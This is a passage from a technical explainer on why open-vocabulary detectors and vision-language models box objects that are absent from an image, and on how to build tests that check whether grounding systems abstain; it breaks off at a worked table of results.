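# False detections of absent objects in open-vocabulary detectors, and how verification lets grounding systems abstain

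## How a detector answers a text query, and what can go wrong

An open-vocabulary detector is a model that takes an image and free text and returns boxes around whatever the text names. Given the word "dog", it should draw a box around each dog in the image, or no box if there are no dogs. Many detectors draw a box even when the named object is absent. *Fantastic Tractor-Dogs and How Not to Find Them with Open-Vocabulary Detectors* (Ruis, Burghouts and Kuijf, 2026) shows a photograph of a golden retriever, with no tractor in it, on which Grounding DINO, a widely used detector, confidently drew a box labeled "tractor".

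Grounding means finding the image region that a phrase refers to, and the object is the phrase's referent. "Tractor" has no referent in the retriever photograph, so it is an absent query, and the box on the dog is a false detection, meaning a box returned for an absent query. A system abstains when it returns no box because the referent is missing or unclear, or when it holds back the action that would have followed.

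### From text to scored boxes

Older detectors work with a fixed list of classes. *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the detector GLIP, uses nearly the same formula for the old design and the new one. In both, an image encoder turns the picture into feature vectors, one for each candidate region, and these vectors form the rows of a matrix O. A fixed-class detector multiplies O by a matrix W of learned weights, with one row per class, so that S = OWᵀ holds a score for every region and every class. The standard COCO dataset has 80 classes, so a detector for it has 80 rows in W. None of the rows stands for "red mug", and adding one takes new labelled pictures and more training.

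GLIP replaces W with a matrix P, which a text encoder computes from the user's query, so the scores become S = OPᵀ. Each entry is the dot product of a region's vector and a word's vector, which grows as the two align. Training on images paired with text has brought the vectors for an object and its name closer together, so a high score is meant to indicate that the region shows what the word names. If a phrase has several words or word pieces, GLIP averages their scores. The query now serves as the list of classes. Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) point out in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers* that a detector with fixed classes is the special case in which the query lists every class name. The query "red mug" is a list with one entry.

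*Grounding DINO* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) uses the same dot product but adds more processing steps around it. One network turns the image into more than 10,000 feature vectors, and the language model BERT turns the query into at most 256. Six layers then pass information between the two sets. For each image vector, the model computes the dot product with every text vector and keeps the largest value. It takes the 900 image vectors with the highest values as starting points for candidate boxes. It always takes 900, so the same number of candidates goes forward even when the queried object is absent. Six more layers refine the candidates, and each candidate ends up with box coordinates and a score between 0 and 1 for its match with the text.

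Nearly all of these 900 boxes are useless, so the software usually discards any box that scores below a confidence threshold. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (He, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.35 for Grounding DINO. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.25 when testing the same detector on descriptive phrases, because the detector's official demo does. This difference can change the answer. Suppose a red mug scores 0.71 for "red mug", a blue mug next to it scores 0.31, and everything else scores under 0.1. The detector returns only the red mug at a threshold of 0.35, but both mugs at 0.25.

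For descriptions of a single object, such as "the mug next to the kettle", Liu and colleagues use no threshold and return the highest-scoring of 900 candidates. A detector in this mode always returns a detection, even when the object is absent. This is the first thing to check for when reusing such code on a robot.

The score measures how well one region matches the text, and it may be a poor estimate of whether the named object is in the image at all. A few newer detectors estimate that separately. For example, *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025), Meta's model for outlining every instance of a short noun phrase, computes a "presence" score and multiplies every candidate's score by it.

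### Early fusion and late interaction

Detectors differ in when they first combine text and image information. In an early-fusion detector, layers inside the network mix the two before any box has a score. They usually do this through cross-attention, in which each image vector takes in a weighted blend of the text vectors, with larger weights for the words that fit it better. GLIP and Grounding DINO both work this way, and in both the text vectors also take in image information. SAM 3 is an early-fusion detector too, because an encoder in the middle of the network conditions its image features on the prompt. In all three, changing the query changes the image features. Ruis and colleagues trace errors like the tractor example to these mixing layers.

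A late-interaction detector processes text and image separately and compares them only at the last step. The clearest example is OWL-ViT, from Minderer and colleagues. Its image encoder outputs at least 576 vectors, each of which yields a box and a description of its contents. A separate text encoder turns the query into a vector, which the detector compares with each description. The boxes and descriptions don't depend on the query, so a user can replace the text vector with one computed from a photograph of the wanted object, which helps with machine parts that have no common name. OWLv2, the successor to OWL-ViT, and WeDetect, a faster detector from Tencent, also use late interaction.

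The obvious advantage of late interaction is speed. When a request changes from "red mug" to "blue mug", OWL-ViT can reuse everything it computed from the image, while Grounding DINO has to mix the image and text features again. Fu, Su and colleagues (2025) calculate in *WeDetect* that Grounding DINO, at 40 category names per prompt, needs 31 passes over each image to cover the 1,203 categories in the LVIS dataset, which takes several seconds.

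Supporters of early fusion argue that it helps a detector interpret language. Li and colleagues hold that deep mixing is crucial for image features that respond to the prompt, and Ruis and colleagues consider late interaction ill-suited to phrases that single out one object by its relations to others. Fu and colleagues disagree when the query is a category name, reporting that WeDetect without fusion does better than detectors that have it. For complicated descriptions, though, they pass WeDetect's candidate boxes to a vision-language model that judges each one against the phrase, which suggests that they also see a need for deeper mixing on long queries.

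Some models are hard to classify. Ruis and colleagues class YOLO-World, a real-time detector, as late interaction. Yet *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) describes a detector that uses its text features both in the final comparison and earlier, in the layers that combine image features. Fu and colleagues likewise count those earlier layers as fusion and leave them out of WeDetect. For a borderline model like this one, the architecture diagram is a better guide than the label.

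### Models that write their boxes as text

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also reads images, and many can now do a detector's job. When a user asks for the red mug, the model writes the coordinates of a box's corners as ordinary text. *BOP-Refer* (Hodan, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 17 such models from the Gemini, GPT, Claude, Qwen and Gemma families. All of them return boxes, including the GPT models, which have no documented box format but give pixel coordinates when asked.

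Models write box coordinates in different formats, and mistaking one format for another puts the box in the wrong place. Qwen2.5-VL writes positions in pixels, digit by digit. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, scales them to a range from 0 to 1000 (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). In an image 2,000 pixels wide, a horizontal coordinate of 500 therefore means pixel 500 for the older model and pixel 1,000 for the newer one. Rex-Omni, from Jiang and colleagues, has a special vocabulary of 1,000 coordinate symbols and uses four of them for each box, whereas spelling out the numbers would take 15 symbols.

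For someone who needs a system that can abstain, the larger difference is that a VLM's text answer contains no score. A detector returns 900 scored candidates and leaves the cut-off to the user, whereas a VLM returns only a finished answer, so the user has no threshold to raise. The VLM does compute a probability for each symbol it writes, and a developer with access to these probabilities can average them over the coordinates. However, *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes...* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds that this average is a weak indicator of whether the box is right. Jiang and colleagues do not use the standard accuracy measure for detectors, which needs a confidence for every box, because models of this type often have no reliable one.

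The output text therefore has to indicate when an object is absent. Rex-Omni's output format uses the word "None" in place of coordinates when a phrase has no referent in the image. With other models, the developer has to specify the format of an empty answer in the prompt, and the software that reads the reply has to accept it.

### One request in four kitchens

Suppose a person tells a household robot, "bring me the red mug". The robot photographs the kitchen counter and passes the photo and the phrase "red mug" to its detector. The detector's output should depend on what is on the counter.

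| On the counter | Kind of query | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| One red mug, next to a kettle | One match | A box around the mug; the robot fetches it |
| Two red mugs | Several matches (ambiguous query) | Both boxes, and no grasp until it is clear which mug the person means |
| A blue mug and a red bowl | Near match (absent query) | No box |
| A kettle and a loaf of bread | No match (absent query) | No box |

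Most people imagine the first kitchen when they try out a detector, and it is the only one where a system that always returns its best box is correct.

In the second kitchen, the robot can be stuck even when the detector is correct. Two boxes are a perfect answer to "find every red mug", but "the red mug" implies that there is only one. Clearer wording avoids the problem in some cases. Hodan and colleagues include queries such as "the biggest mug", which picks out one object from several, and "all mugs on the table", which refers to the whole set. "The red mug" does neither, so software that takes the higher of two nearly equal scores is making a choice that the person should make.

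The blue mug in the third kitchen and the red bowl each match only part of the query "red mug". Researchers call a query like this a hard negative, meaning that the requested object is absent but something in the image nearly matches it. Jiang and colleagues show Grounding DINO boxing all the apples in an image when the prompt is "red apple". The person might be happy with a blue mug, but only they can decide that, and a box labelled "red mug" hides the fact that they have a choice. It can also be unclear whether an object matches at all, as when the mug is burgundy. Carion and colleagues ran into this ambiguity with words like "large" and "cozy", and with "mouse", which can mean an animal or a computer accessory. They had three experts annotate each test item and accepted more than one reading as correct.

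In the fourth kitchen, as in the retriever photograph, the queried object is absent. Nothing on the counter resembles a red mug, so any box is a false detection. *Towards Understanding Visual Grounding in Visual Language Models* (2025) describes the usual metric for queries that may have no target. When the target is absent, an empty output scores 1 and an output with even one box scores 0.

"Absent" here means absent from the image. The red mug may be in the dishwasher or behind the bread on the counter, but "no box" is still the right output for that photograph, though the robot may have good reason to take another one.

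### When a robot acts on a false detection

Suppose that in the fourth kitchen the detector returns a box around the kettle, with the label "red mug" and a score above the threshold. The later steps have no information about mugs, so they can't correct the label. A typical system, such as He's test system, outlines the object inside the box, reads its distance from a depth camera and converts the outline into a position in the room. The robot's log records a successful detection, and its arm grasps whatever is at that position. If the kettle is full of boiling water, the robot then brings something dangerous to the person who asked for a mug.

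Inaccurate boxes are a different and milder problem. As Cui and colleagues observe, a robot may still grasp the right object if the box around it is loose, but not if the box is around another object. A detector that draws very tight boxes can therefore still be unsafe to act on.

A false detection can also stop a robot from looking further. Some systems move the camera to search for the target only when the detector's confidence is low. A simulation by He places a soup can behind a wall of other groceries. Grounding DINO still returns confident boxes when the can is out of view, but they lie on similar items in front of it. A robot that looks again only when the score is low would stay where it is and report the can as found. Under the same rule, the robot in the third kitchen would accept the blue mug even if a red one were hidden behind the bowl.

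Software agents that operate a computer from screenshots run the same risk. If an agent is told to press "Save draft" on a page without that button, and its model returns a box around the most similar-looking button instead, the agent may press "Send" before anyone can check the match.

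## Why detectors report objects that are not there

False detections have several causes, and fixing one can leave the others in place. Early-fusion detectors mix a query's words into the image features even when nothing in the picture matches them. Detectors also propose boxes for objects of any kind, train on pictures that nearly always contain a named object, and may learn to associate certain objects with certain scenes. For VLMs that write coordinates as text, the training examples may be another cause.

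### Attention weights always add up to one

To set the weights with which an image vector blends in the text, an early-fusion detector computes a match score s between that vector and every token of the query. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

The weights the layer gives to the words are all positive and add up to one, so it can shift weight from one word to another but can't give every word zero.

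Suppose the query is the single word "tractor", and the image vector for a dog scores −1 against it, a poor match. The weight is exp(−1) / exp(−1) = 1. It would also be 1 if the score were −100, or if the vector showed a real tractor and scored +100. The dog's vector takes in the whole "tractor" vector because the query has no other word to share the weight.

A second word gives the weight somewhere else to go. The scores in this table are invented, but the arithmetic is the detector's own.

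| Image region | Query | Match scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | "tractor" | −1 | tractor 1.00 |
| Dog | "tractor", "grass" | −1, −1 | tractor 0.50, grass 0.50 |
| Lawn | "tractor", "grass" | −1, 3 | tractor 0.02, grass 0.98 |

The lawn now matches one of the words, so it takes in almost nothing of "tractor". The dog matches neither word, so it takes in half of each.

The layer multiplies the blend by a learned scale and adds the result to the image vector. The scale starts at one sixth in OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet.models.utils.vlfuse_helper*, which implements GLIP's fusion layer, and at 0.0001 in the Hugging Face (2024) code for Grounding DINO. Training adjusts the scale, but afterwards it is the same for every image and query, so it can't drop to zero just for the picture without a tractor. A small scale weakens the influence of all words, including those for objects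 that are present.

### Attention maps for a dog, a tractor and some grass

Ruis and colleagues plotted where the weight goes in LLMDet, an early-fusion detector built on Grounding DINO's design. They used the retriever photograph and the first layer that mixes text and image. With the prompt "dog", the image vectors for the dog and for parts of the background take in the word. With "tractor", almost all the image vectors take in the word, including those that show the dog. The later stages then receive a well-formed candidate object whose features contain the word "tractor", and they label it a tractor.

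When "grass" is added to the prompt, the vectors for the lawn attend to "grass", the others take in a mixture of the prompt's words, and the detector returns only the grass. Ruis and colleagues report that a false detection usually disappears when the prompt also names something that is in the picture. The detector evidently has the information to distinguish a dog from a tractor, but doesn't use it when the prompt names only "tractor".

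Attention maps like these can mislead because they show where a model attends, and only by intervening on that attention can we tell whether it affects the answer. In *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026) find that some image tokens in VLMs draw heavy attention whatever the question is, and that redirecting this attention leaves the model's answers unchanged.

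Ruis and colleagues tried two kinds of fix. First, they looked at the attention heads in each fusion layer, which compute their weights separately, and disabled the ones that respond most strongly to absent classes or smoothed their weights. This improved results somewhat but made the detector noticeably worse at finding objects that were present. The second fix, adding meaningless tokens called attention sinks to the prompt, worked much better and removed almost all of these false detections without retraining. They also added tokens on the image side, and concluded that the errors come mainly from image vectors taking in information from words, rather than from words taking in information from the image.

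This is good evidence that the fusion layers contribute to the problem. How much the softmax alone contributes is less clear, because the detector also treats each meaningless token as a class, and the software discards any box labeled with one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra labels at the scoring stage rather than from the redirected attention.

### Special tokens in the prompt

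Ruis and colleagues explain the "tractor" map by saying that the image vectors have no other prompt token to attend to. The code is slightly more complicated, because Grounding DINO's text encoder adds start and end markers to every query, and the usual prompt format adds a full stop after each phrase. The query "tractor" therefore reaches the fusion layers as four tokens. The Hugging Face code excludes only padding from the softmax, so all four can receive weight.

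Whether the three extra tokens help depends on their scores. If each scores −3 with the dog's vector and "tractor" scores −1, "tractor" still gets 71% of the weight. If the opening marker scored 3 instead, it would get 98% and "tractor" only 2%. The second pattern is common in language models. Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025), in *Attention Sinks*, describe how these models concentrate attention on a few tokens, commonly the first token and punctuation marks, which often lack direct meaning. A detector could in principle have learned to send its unwanted attention to the markers in the same way.

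The maps suggest that LLMDet hasn't learned it, since nearly all the image vectors still take in "tractor". The full stop would be a poor outlet anyway. The original Grounding DINO code (IDEA, 2023) lets a full stop exchange information with the phrase before it, so its vector can carry some of the meaning of "tractor". The opening and closing markers would make better outlets because they exchange information with no other text token, and so enter the first fusion layer unchanged by the query.

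The sum-to-one rule can therefore cause false detections when the network doesn't assign spare weight to the markers, but it doesn't force them by itself. The network doesn't use the markers this way, probably because training never required it to, though these experiments don't test that explanation.

### Late-interaction detectors and look-alikes

A late-interaction detector like OWL-ViT has no layer in which the word "tractor" could change the dog's image vector, and its final comparison can give every region a low score. If fusion layers cause these false detections, late-interaction detectors should report absent objects less often than detectors with fusion layers.

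Ruis and colleagues compared eight detectors, raising the threshold to make false detections rare. The early-fusion detectors lost much of their accuracy on present objects, while the late-interaction detectors lost little. This isn't a controlled experiment, because the detectors differ in more than their fusion layers, but the gap is large and in the expected direction.

Two detectors in the late-interaction group do mix some text into the image features. OV-DINO uses what the subtitle of *OV-DINO* (2024) calls "language-aware selective fusion". *YOLO-World* (2024) gives the formula for the other detector, YOLO-World. For each position in the image, the layer computes a match score with every class name in the vocabulary and passes the largest through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It then multiplies the image feature by the result. With "tractor" as the only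 word, a match score of −4 gives a factor of 0.02, whereas a softmax would give a weight of 1. The image feature shrinks, and none of the word's vector is added to it. If this difference explains why YOLO-World does well, the problem is a kind of mixing that adds text even when no word matches, rather than mixing text and image in general.

Late-interaction detectors still confuse objects that look alike. Ruis and colleagues describe a Labrador detected as a cocker spaniel and an ordinary pumpkin detected as a jack-o'-lantern. These errors come from the final comparison. A blue mug has the same shape, size and handle as a red mug and differs only in colour, so if the vectors give colour little weight, the blue mug's score can pass the threshold. Early-fusion detectors make these errors as well as their own, and these errors remain after attention sinks have removed most of the others.

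Ruis and colleagues compare the late-interaction detectors to fixed-class ones, which also produce false detections. *From COCO to COCO-FP* (2024) sorts the errors of fixed-class detectors into types and finds that most types become rarer as detectors improve. Background errors, in which the detector gives one of its class names to clutter from outside its list, stay high. Switching to late interaction should therefore reduce false detections but not eliminate them.

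### Any object can receive the label

The tractor box in the retriever photograph outlines the dog correctly but has the wrong label. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the network learns to propose boxes for objects of any class. When the query names something absent, the network attaches that label to one of these boxes more or less at random, because the image features contain information about that label and about no label that fits better.

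If this is right, the number of false detections should depend on what is in the picture and hardly at all on what the query names. Ruis and colleagues tested both predictions on the LVIS dataset, using classes that annotators had confirmed to be absent from each image. They used the 57 classes that also appear in COCO as a stand-in for common objects and compared them with the other 1,146. Both groups averaged 2.3 false detections per class per image, with standard deviations of 0.81 for the common classes and 0.55 for the rest, so few classes were far from the average. Whole phrases that match nothing in the picture can also produce confident boxes.

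The contents of the image made more difference. False detections per absent query rose with the number of medium and large objects in the image, meaning those that cover at least the area of a 64-by-64-pixel square. The correlation was r = 0.34, so the object count accounts for about 12% of the variation. Ruis and colleagues think the true relationship may be stronger, because LVIS annotators don't label everything in an image.

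The hypothesis that labels attach at random is unproven, but it fits the correlation between crowded pictures and false detections, the small spread between classes, and an error in which LLMDet labels a pair of skis "parakeet". Resemblance could also explain some false detections, because a crowded picture contains more things that might look like the queried object. However, resemblance would make some classes much more error-prone than others, which the small spread counts against, and it can't explain the skis.

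A robot's detector will probably return more false detections on a cluttered counter than on a bare table. A developer who tests queries for absent objects only on tidy scenes will therefore underestimate how often the detector makes this error. Replacing a rare word in the query with a common one is unlikely to help, because detectors do equally badly on common and rare classes.

### Training pictures that always contain an answer

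The last step of Grounding DINO can give every candidate box a low score, because its training objective, focal loss, treats each pair of a box and a text token as a separate yes-or-no classification. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list occasional false positives as a limitation, and suggest that more data or further techniques may be needed.

Detectors may report absent objects because they rarely train on examples with nothing to detect. Almost every image in COCO and LVIS contains at least one labelled object, and Ruis and colleagues add that common settings in MMDetection, OpenMMLab's toolkit for training detectors, filter out the images that don't. Developers join many class names into one long training prompt, so the prompts do name absent classes, but nearly always alongside a class that is present.

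Suppose the network trains on the retriever photograph with the prompt "dog, tractor". It does well as long as the trace of "tractor" in the features stays weaker than the trace of "dog", so it doesn't have to learn how much evidence a tractor needs when no other word competes. Ruis and colleagues propose that networks trained this way only weaken the signals for irrelevant words until they fall below the signal for the right one. When the right word is missing, one of these weakened signals is the strongest left, and the detector reports it with confidence.

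Some simple changes to the input support the claim that the evidence is relative. Naming something that is present, such as the grass, usually makes the false tractor detection disappear. Naming more absent objects doesn't help, because the detector then picks one of the absent names. Ruis and colleagues also pasted a small picture of a real tractor into the retriever photograph. The detector found the pasted tractor and stopped labelling the dog as one, although the dog itself hadn't changed. This worked for prominent objects but not for small or hard-to-see ones.

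The claim that the training pictures are to blame is more speculative. A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without many pictures that contain none of the named objects. The evidence from Ruis and colleagues is indirect. When they raise the threshold far enough to make false detections rare, Grounding DINO keeps more than half of its accuracy on COCO's classes but less than a tenth on those of LVIS, even though the two tests use the same pictures. They conclude that the detector learned from COCO not to report those classes when they are absent, and that this did not carry over to other classes. Some versions of Grounding DINO were not trained on COCO, but even these were trained on Objects365, which covers nearly all of COCO's classes.

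Later versions of Grounding DINO are a partial test of whether training can prevent these errors, because their developers greatly increased the share of absent classes in the training data. Ruis and colleagues still found confident errors in them with little effort, including a red panda labelled as "jenga blocks". They argue that no training set can cover every combination of picture and absent object, and that the fusion layers need to change. Their examples show that the errors still occur after the extra training, but not how often, so the added data may still have helped a good deal.

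Detectors also report absent objects when the query is an image instead of text. *Negative Frames Matter in Egocentric Visual Query 2D Localization* (2022) studies systems that search wearable-camera video for an object shown in a cropped picture. The detector missed few objects but raised many false alarms on frames that did not contain the object. For example, when a pair of scissors was out of view, it boxed a towel. Blurry frames produced more false alarms than sharp ones, which the paper attributes to training on sharp images only. Because these queries contain no words, attention to words alone can't explain every false detection.

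### Missing parts in their usual places

Some false detections put the wrong label on a real object, such as "tractor" on a dog. Detectors can also put a box where there is no suitable object, because one usually belongs there. Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert (2021) studied this in *Hallucination in Object Detection* using DelftBikes, a set of 10,000 photographs that each show one bicycle. Annotators marked 22 parts in every photograph as intact, damaged, absent or occluded. If a part was absent or occluded, they drew a box where it would most likely have been.

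Kayhan and colleagues trained three fixed-class detectors on 8,000 of the photographs, using only the parts that were present. They then counted how many missing parts each detector reported in the other 2,000. One count ignored the position of the box, and the other required the area it shared with the expected box to be at least half of the total area the two covered. For comparison, they trained a classifier that lists the parts in a photograph without drawing boxes.

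| System | Present parts found, any position | Missing parts reported, any position | Missing parts reported at the expected position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 92% | 32% | 14% |
| RetinaNet | 99% | 79% | about 20% |
| YOLOv3 | 95% | 77% | about 20% |
| Classifier without boxes | 91% | 32% | not applicable |

An overlap of one half is a strict threshold for a part that isn't there, yet all three detectors met it for a sizeable share of the missing parts. In one example, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet draw a box where a bicycle's front wheel is missing. None of these systems takes text as input, so the softmax over words can't be the cause.

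Detectors tested on DelftBikes report parts that are missing from the bicycle, often in the place where the part would be. Kayhan and colleagues point to the regularity of the pictures as a possible cause. When they plot the average position and size of all 22 parts, the result looks like a bicycle. A network could therefore predict the place of a missing saddle from the frame and wheels around it, or from its usual position in the photograph. The study did not test these explanations against each other and leaves the role of context to future work.

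The figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Kayhan and colleagues count occluded parts as missing, and these make up about 42% of the total. In one photograph, a plastic bag covers the saddle, and a detector that reports a saddle there is arguably correct. They also acknowledge that annotators partly guessed the expected positions. The gap between Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet is harder to dismiss. Both have about the same accuracy by the standard measure, yet RetinaNet reports more than twice as many missing parts, so the standard measure does not capture this problem.

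In kitchens, mugs often stand under the spout of a coffee machine, so a detector trained on many such pictures might box the empty space there when someone asks for a mug. A robot that acted on this box would close its gripper on air.

### Training examples that never answer "none"

VLMs often write a box when the right answer is "none", plausibly because of their training examples. During training, a VLM learns to predict each symbol of a correct answer, and the loss for a symbol is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. If every request to locate something has a box as its answer, a model that always starts a box with probability 1 has zero loss on the first symbol. It can achieve this without checking whether the object is there.

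Now suppose that one request in ten names an absent object and has "none" as its answer. A model that ignores the picture does best by giving "none" a probability of 0.1 every time, for an average loss of about 0.33. A model that checks the picture correctly can reduce the loss to zero. This difference comes from changing the examples, with the same loss function. A reward for overlap with the correct box would also fail to teach the model to answer "none" if every training request has a box, because an empty answer would get no reward.

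We can infer from this argument what the training encourages, but not how a particular VLM behaves. Other parts of its training, such as questions about whether an object is present, might carry over to requests for boxes. The argument also doesn't apply to models trained on examples with empty answers. The natural test is to retrain a VLM with queries for absent objects.

The wording of the request may also contribute to false detections. "Where is the red mug?" presupposes that there is one, while "Is there a red mug?" does not. *When Prompts Override Vision* (2026), a study of prompt-induced errors in VLMs, separates these two kinds of question in its training data. The researchers add contrasting hints to questions about the same image, such as a sentence stating that an absent object is visible, to elicit different answers from the model. The study concerns text answers, so applying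 it to box coordinates is an extrapolation.

The researchers generated the training pictures with an image model and used Grounding DINO to verify which objects were present and which were absent, keeping about 27,000 samples. If Grounding DINO falsely detects an object during this check, the training data will record an absent object as present, and the VLM will learn the mistake. Anyone who collects absent queries automatically could face the same problem.

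## Building a test that includes absent objects

A detector can score well on COCO, LVIS and RefCOCO, three standard datasets, and still box a kettle when asked for a red mug that isn't in the image. These datasets mostly avoid cases where the only query names an absent object. Testing whether a system abstains requires such queries, and the results depend heavily on which ones are chosen. One VLM rejects 77% of the queries for absent objects in one dataset and none of those in another.

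### Why the standard scores miss the fault

COCO's annotators looked for all 80 classes in every picture, so a box for an absent class counts as an error. But testers usually put all 80 names in one prompt, and at least one of those objects is nearly always in the picture. Ruis and colleagues point out that this hides the false detections a model makes when nothing named in the prompt is present.

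The usual metric, average precision (AP), hides the fault further. To compute it, one sorts the boxes for a class by score and, after each box, records precision (the share of boxes so far that are right) and recall (the share of objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and it depends only on the order of the boxes. A detector that scores its right boxes 0.9 and its false ones 0.8 has the same AP as one that scores them 0.9 and 0.1, although a threshold of 0.35 removes the false boxes only for the second detector.

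For this reason, Carion and colleagues built their benchmark, SA-Co, around a fixed confidence cut-off. They discard SAM 3's boxes with confidence below 0.5, and for older detectors they use the cut-off that worked best on LVIS. The small version of Grounding DINO and a version of OWLv2 have similar APs on COCO, 45.7 and 46.1. In SA-Co's Gold subset, 84.4% of the phrases name something absent from the picture. The two detectors score 0.15 and 0.57 there on a measure of how well they tell present phrases from absent ones, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

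LVIS has too many classes for annotators to check each picture for all of them. Minderer and colleagues describe how its labels list some classes as present and some as absent, and leave the rest undetermined. *TIDE* (2020), which introduced a toolkit for sorting detection errors, notes that the LVIS scoring code ignores most detections because nobody has established whether their classes are in the picture. If no annotator checked the retriever photograph for tractors, the tractor box does not lower the detector's score.

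Every phrase in RefCOCO and its variants RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg describes an object in its picture. A box counts as right if its intersection over union (IoU) with the correct box, meaning the area they share divided by the total area they cover, is at least 0.5. Because no query is for an absent object, a system loses nothing by always returning its best box. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate the Generalization of Detection?*, object that a deployed detector can't know in advance whether the phrase has anything to do with the picture. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GroundingME*, tested the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B on RefCOCOg. It found 88.2% of the objects described, but when they edited the phrases so that the descriptions no longer fitted, it rejected only 30.5% of them.

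### Putting the test set together

1. Take pictures with the camera and in the places where the system will work. Include cluttered scenes as well as tidy ones.
2. For each picture, write at least one query for something that is there and several for things that aren't. Record how you made each absent query, because an average over easy and hard ones hides which kind fails.
3. Have two people check every absent query against its picture without telling them the expected answer. Drop the queries on which they disagree, or score them separately.
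4. Set some scenes aside for choosing the threshold and the prompt, and report no results on them. All pictures of a scene belong in the same part, or the system will meet near-copies of its tuning data in the test.
5. Send the queries the way the finished system will send them, which for a robot usually means one at a time. Carion and colleagues found that Grounding DINO and LLMDet did much better with many phrases in one prompt, so they gave them 30 at once on SA-Co/Gold. Scores from that set-up are too optimistic for a robot that asks for one mug.
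6. Save every box with its score, and keep deliberate empty answers apart from replies that the software couldn't read. Both produce no box, but only the first is a rejection.

A small test gives imprecise results. If a system rejects 60 of 100 absent queries, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 percentage points, so another system that rejects 65 may be no better. Even a system that makes no false detections on 100 absent queries could plausibly fail on 3% of similar ones.

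### Absent queries from easy to hard

The examples below run roughly from easy to hard. The order is approximate, since difficulty also depends on the picture and the wording.

| Source of the query | In the picture | Query |
|---|---|---|
| A phrase from another picture | A street with parked cars | "the red mug next to the kettle" |
| A label that annotators confirmed absent | A retriever on a lawn | "tractor" |
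| A yes-or-no question about an absent object | A table with plates and forks | "Is there a knife in the image?" |
| A phrase with no target | Two men in caps | "the man with the umbrella" |
| A description of something missing | A refrigerator full of fruit | "refrigerator without fruit" |
| A phrase with an edited detail | A blue mug in front of a kettle | "the blue mug behind the kettle" |
| An object erased from the picture | A coffee machine whose mug an editor has removed | "the mug" |

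**Swapped phrases** take almost no work to make. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) move RefCOCOg phrases to other pictures until 30% of the queries describe an absent object. Most swaps should be easy to refuse, because a street scene, for example, contains nothing like a mug. Even so, when asked for a bounding box, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused only 17% of them, and the newer Qwen3-VL-8B refused 66%. Swaps are harder to refuse when the new picture shows a similar setting.

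LVIS provides many **labels that people have already confirmed absent**. Most are plain class names, so they can expose the tractor error but not confusion between a red mug and a blue one.

POPE is a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its three versions pick the absent object at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that usually appear alongside those in the picture, such as a missing knife on a table with forks. Ma and colleagues report accuracies of 88.4%, 87.5% and 86.4% for a VLM that answers these questions directly, so questions about likelier objects are only slightly harder. On the hardest version, it wrongly answers "yes" for only 4.9% of the absent objects. POPE doesn't test what a model does when asked to draw a box around an object, and the low refusal rates on swapped phrases suggest that a good POPE score does little to rule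 out false detections.

**gRefCOCO** extends RefCOCO with phrases that fit no object and phrases that fit several. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (Yang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most widely used test of this kind.

**D3** includes descriptions of absence, such as "refrigerator without fruit". This query has no match only if every refrigerator in the picture contains fruit. If one has no fruit, the system should draw a box around it, so it can't pass by refusing whenever a query contains "without". Detectors tend to ignore the negation instead. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) finds that GLIP and FIBER, another detector that fuses text with image features, often treat "not X" as "X".

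**Edited phrases** are hard to reject because most of the phrase still fits the picture. FineCops-Ref changes an object, an attribute or a relation, for example "in front of" to "behind". It also includes edited pictures. OVDEval, from Yao and colleagues, changes a colour, a material, a verb or a position word, or deletes "not". FG-OVD changes attributes such as colour and material. GroundingME has 201 queries for absent objects, which annotators made by adding errors to long descriptions. One describes a child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black pants, but the picture shows a child in a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts.

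OVDEval needs care as a test of abstention because the detector usually receives right and wrong labels together. Suppose a picture shows a red car and a blue car, and a detector that ignores colour puts both labels on both cars. Each label then has one right box and one wrong one, for a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an AP of 0.5. Yao and colleagues propose a stricter score, NMS-AP, which keeps only the highest-scoring box on each object. Grounding DINO drops from 35.3 under AP to 10.7 under NMS-AP on relationships, but only from 55.3 to 52.5 on ordinary COCO classes. NMS-AP still tests only whether the right label scores higher than the wrong one. A robot looking for a blue mug supplies no competing label, so a test of abstention should give the detector the edited phrase on its own.

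**Erasing an object** from a picture leaves surroundings that still suggest it should be there. In *From Routing Signals to Selective Review*, Guo, Fayyaz and Peng (2026) ask the same question about paired pictures, one with the object and one without it. For the pairs in their final test, people checked that the edited picture contained no other object of the same category. Because both pictures get the same question, the wording doesn't reveal which one lacks the object. When Guo and colleagues trained a classifier to predict absence from the words alone, it did no better than chance.

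Erasing an object can leave traces in the picture, though. A classifier that read Qwen3-VL's internal signals ranked an edited picture above an original 99.9% of the time on the dataset it was trained on, but only 81% on a second dataset. The classifier may have learned partly to spot the editing, although the datasets could differ in other ways. A safer method for a robot is to photograph the counter with the mug on it, then remove the mug and photograph the counter again.

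### The measures, worked through one example

Suppose a test has 20 present queries, each with one referent, and 10 absent ones. At its chosen threshold, a detector gives these results:

| | Right box | Only a wrong box | No box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present queries | 16 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| Absent queries | – | 4 | 6 | 10 |

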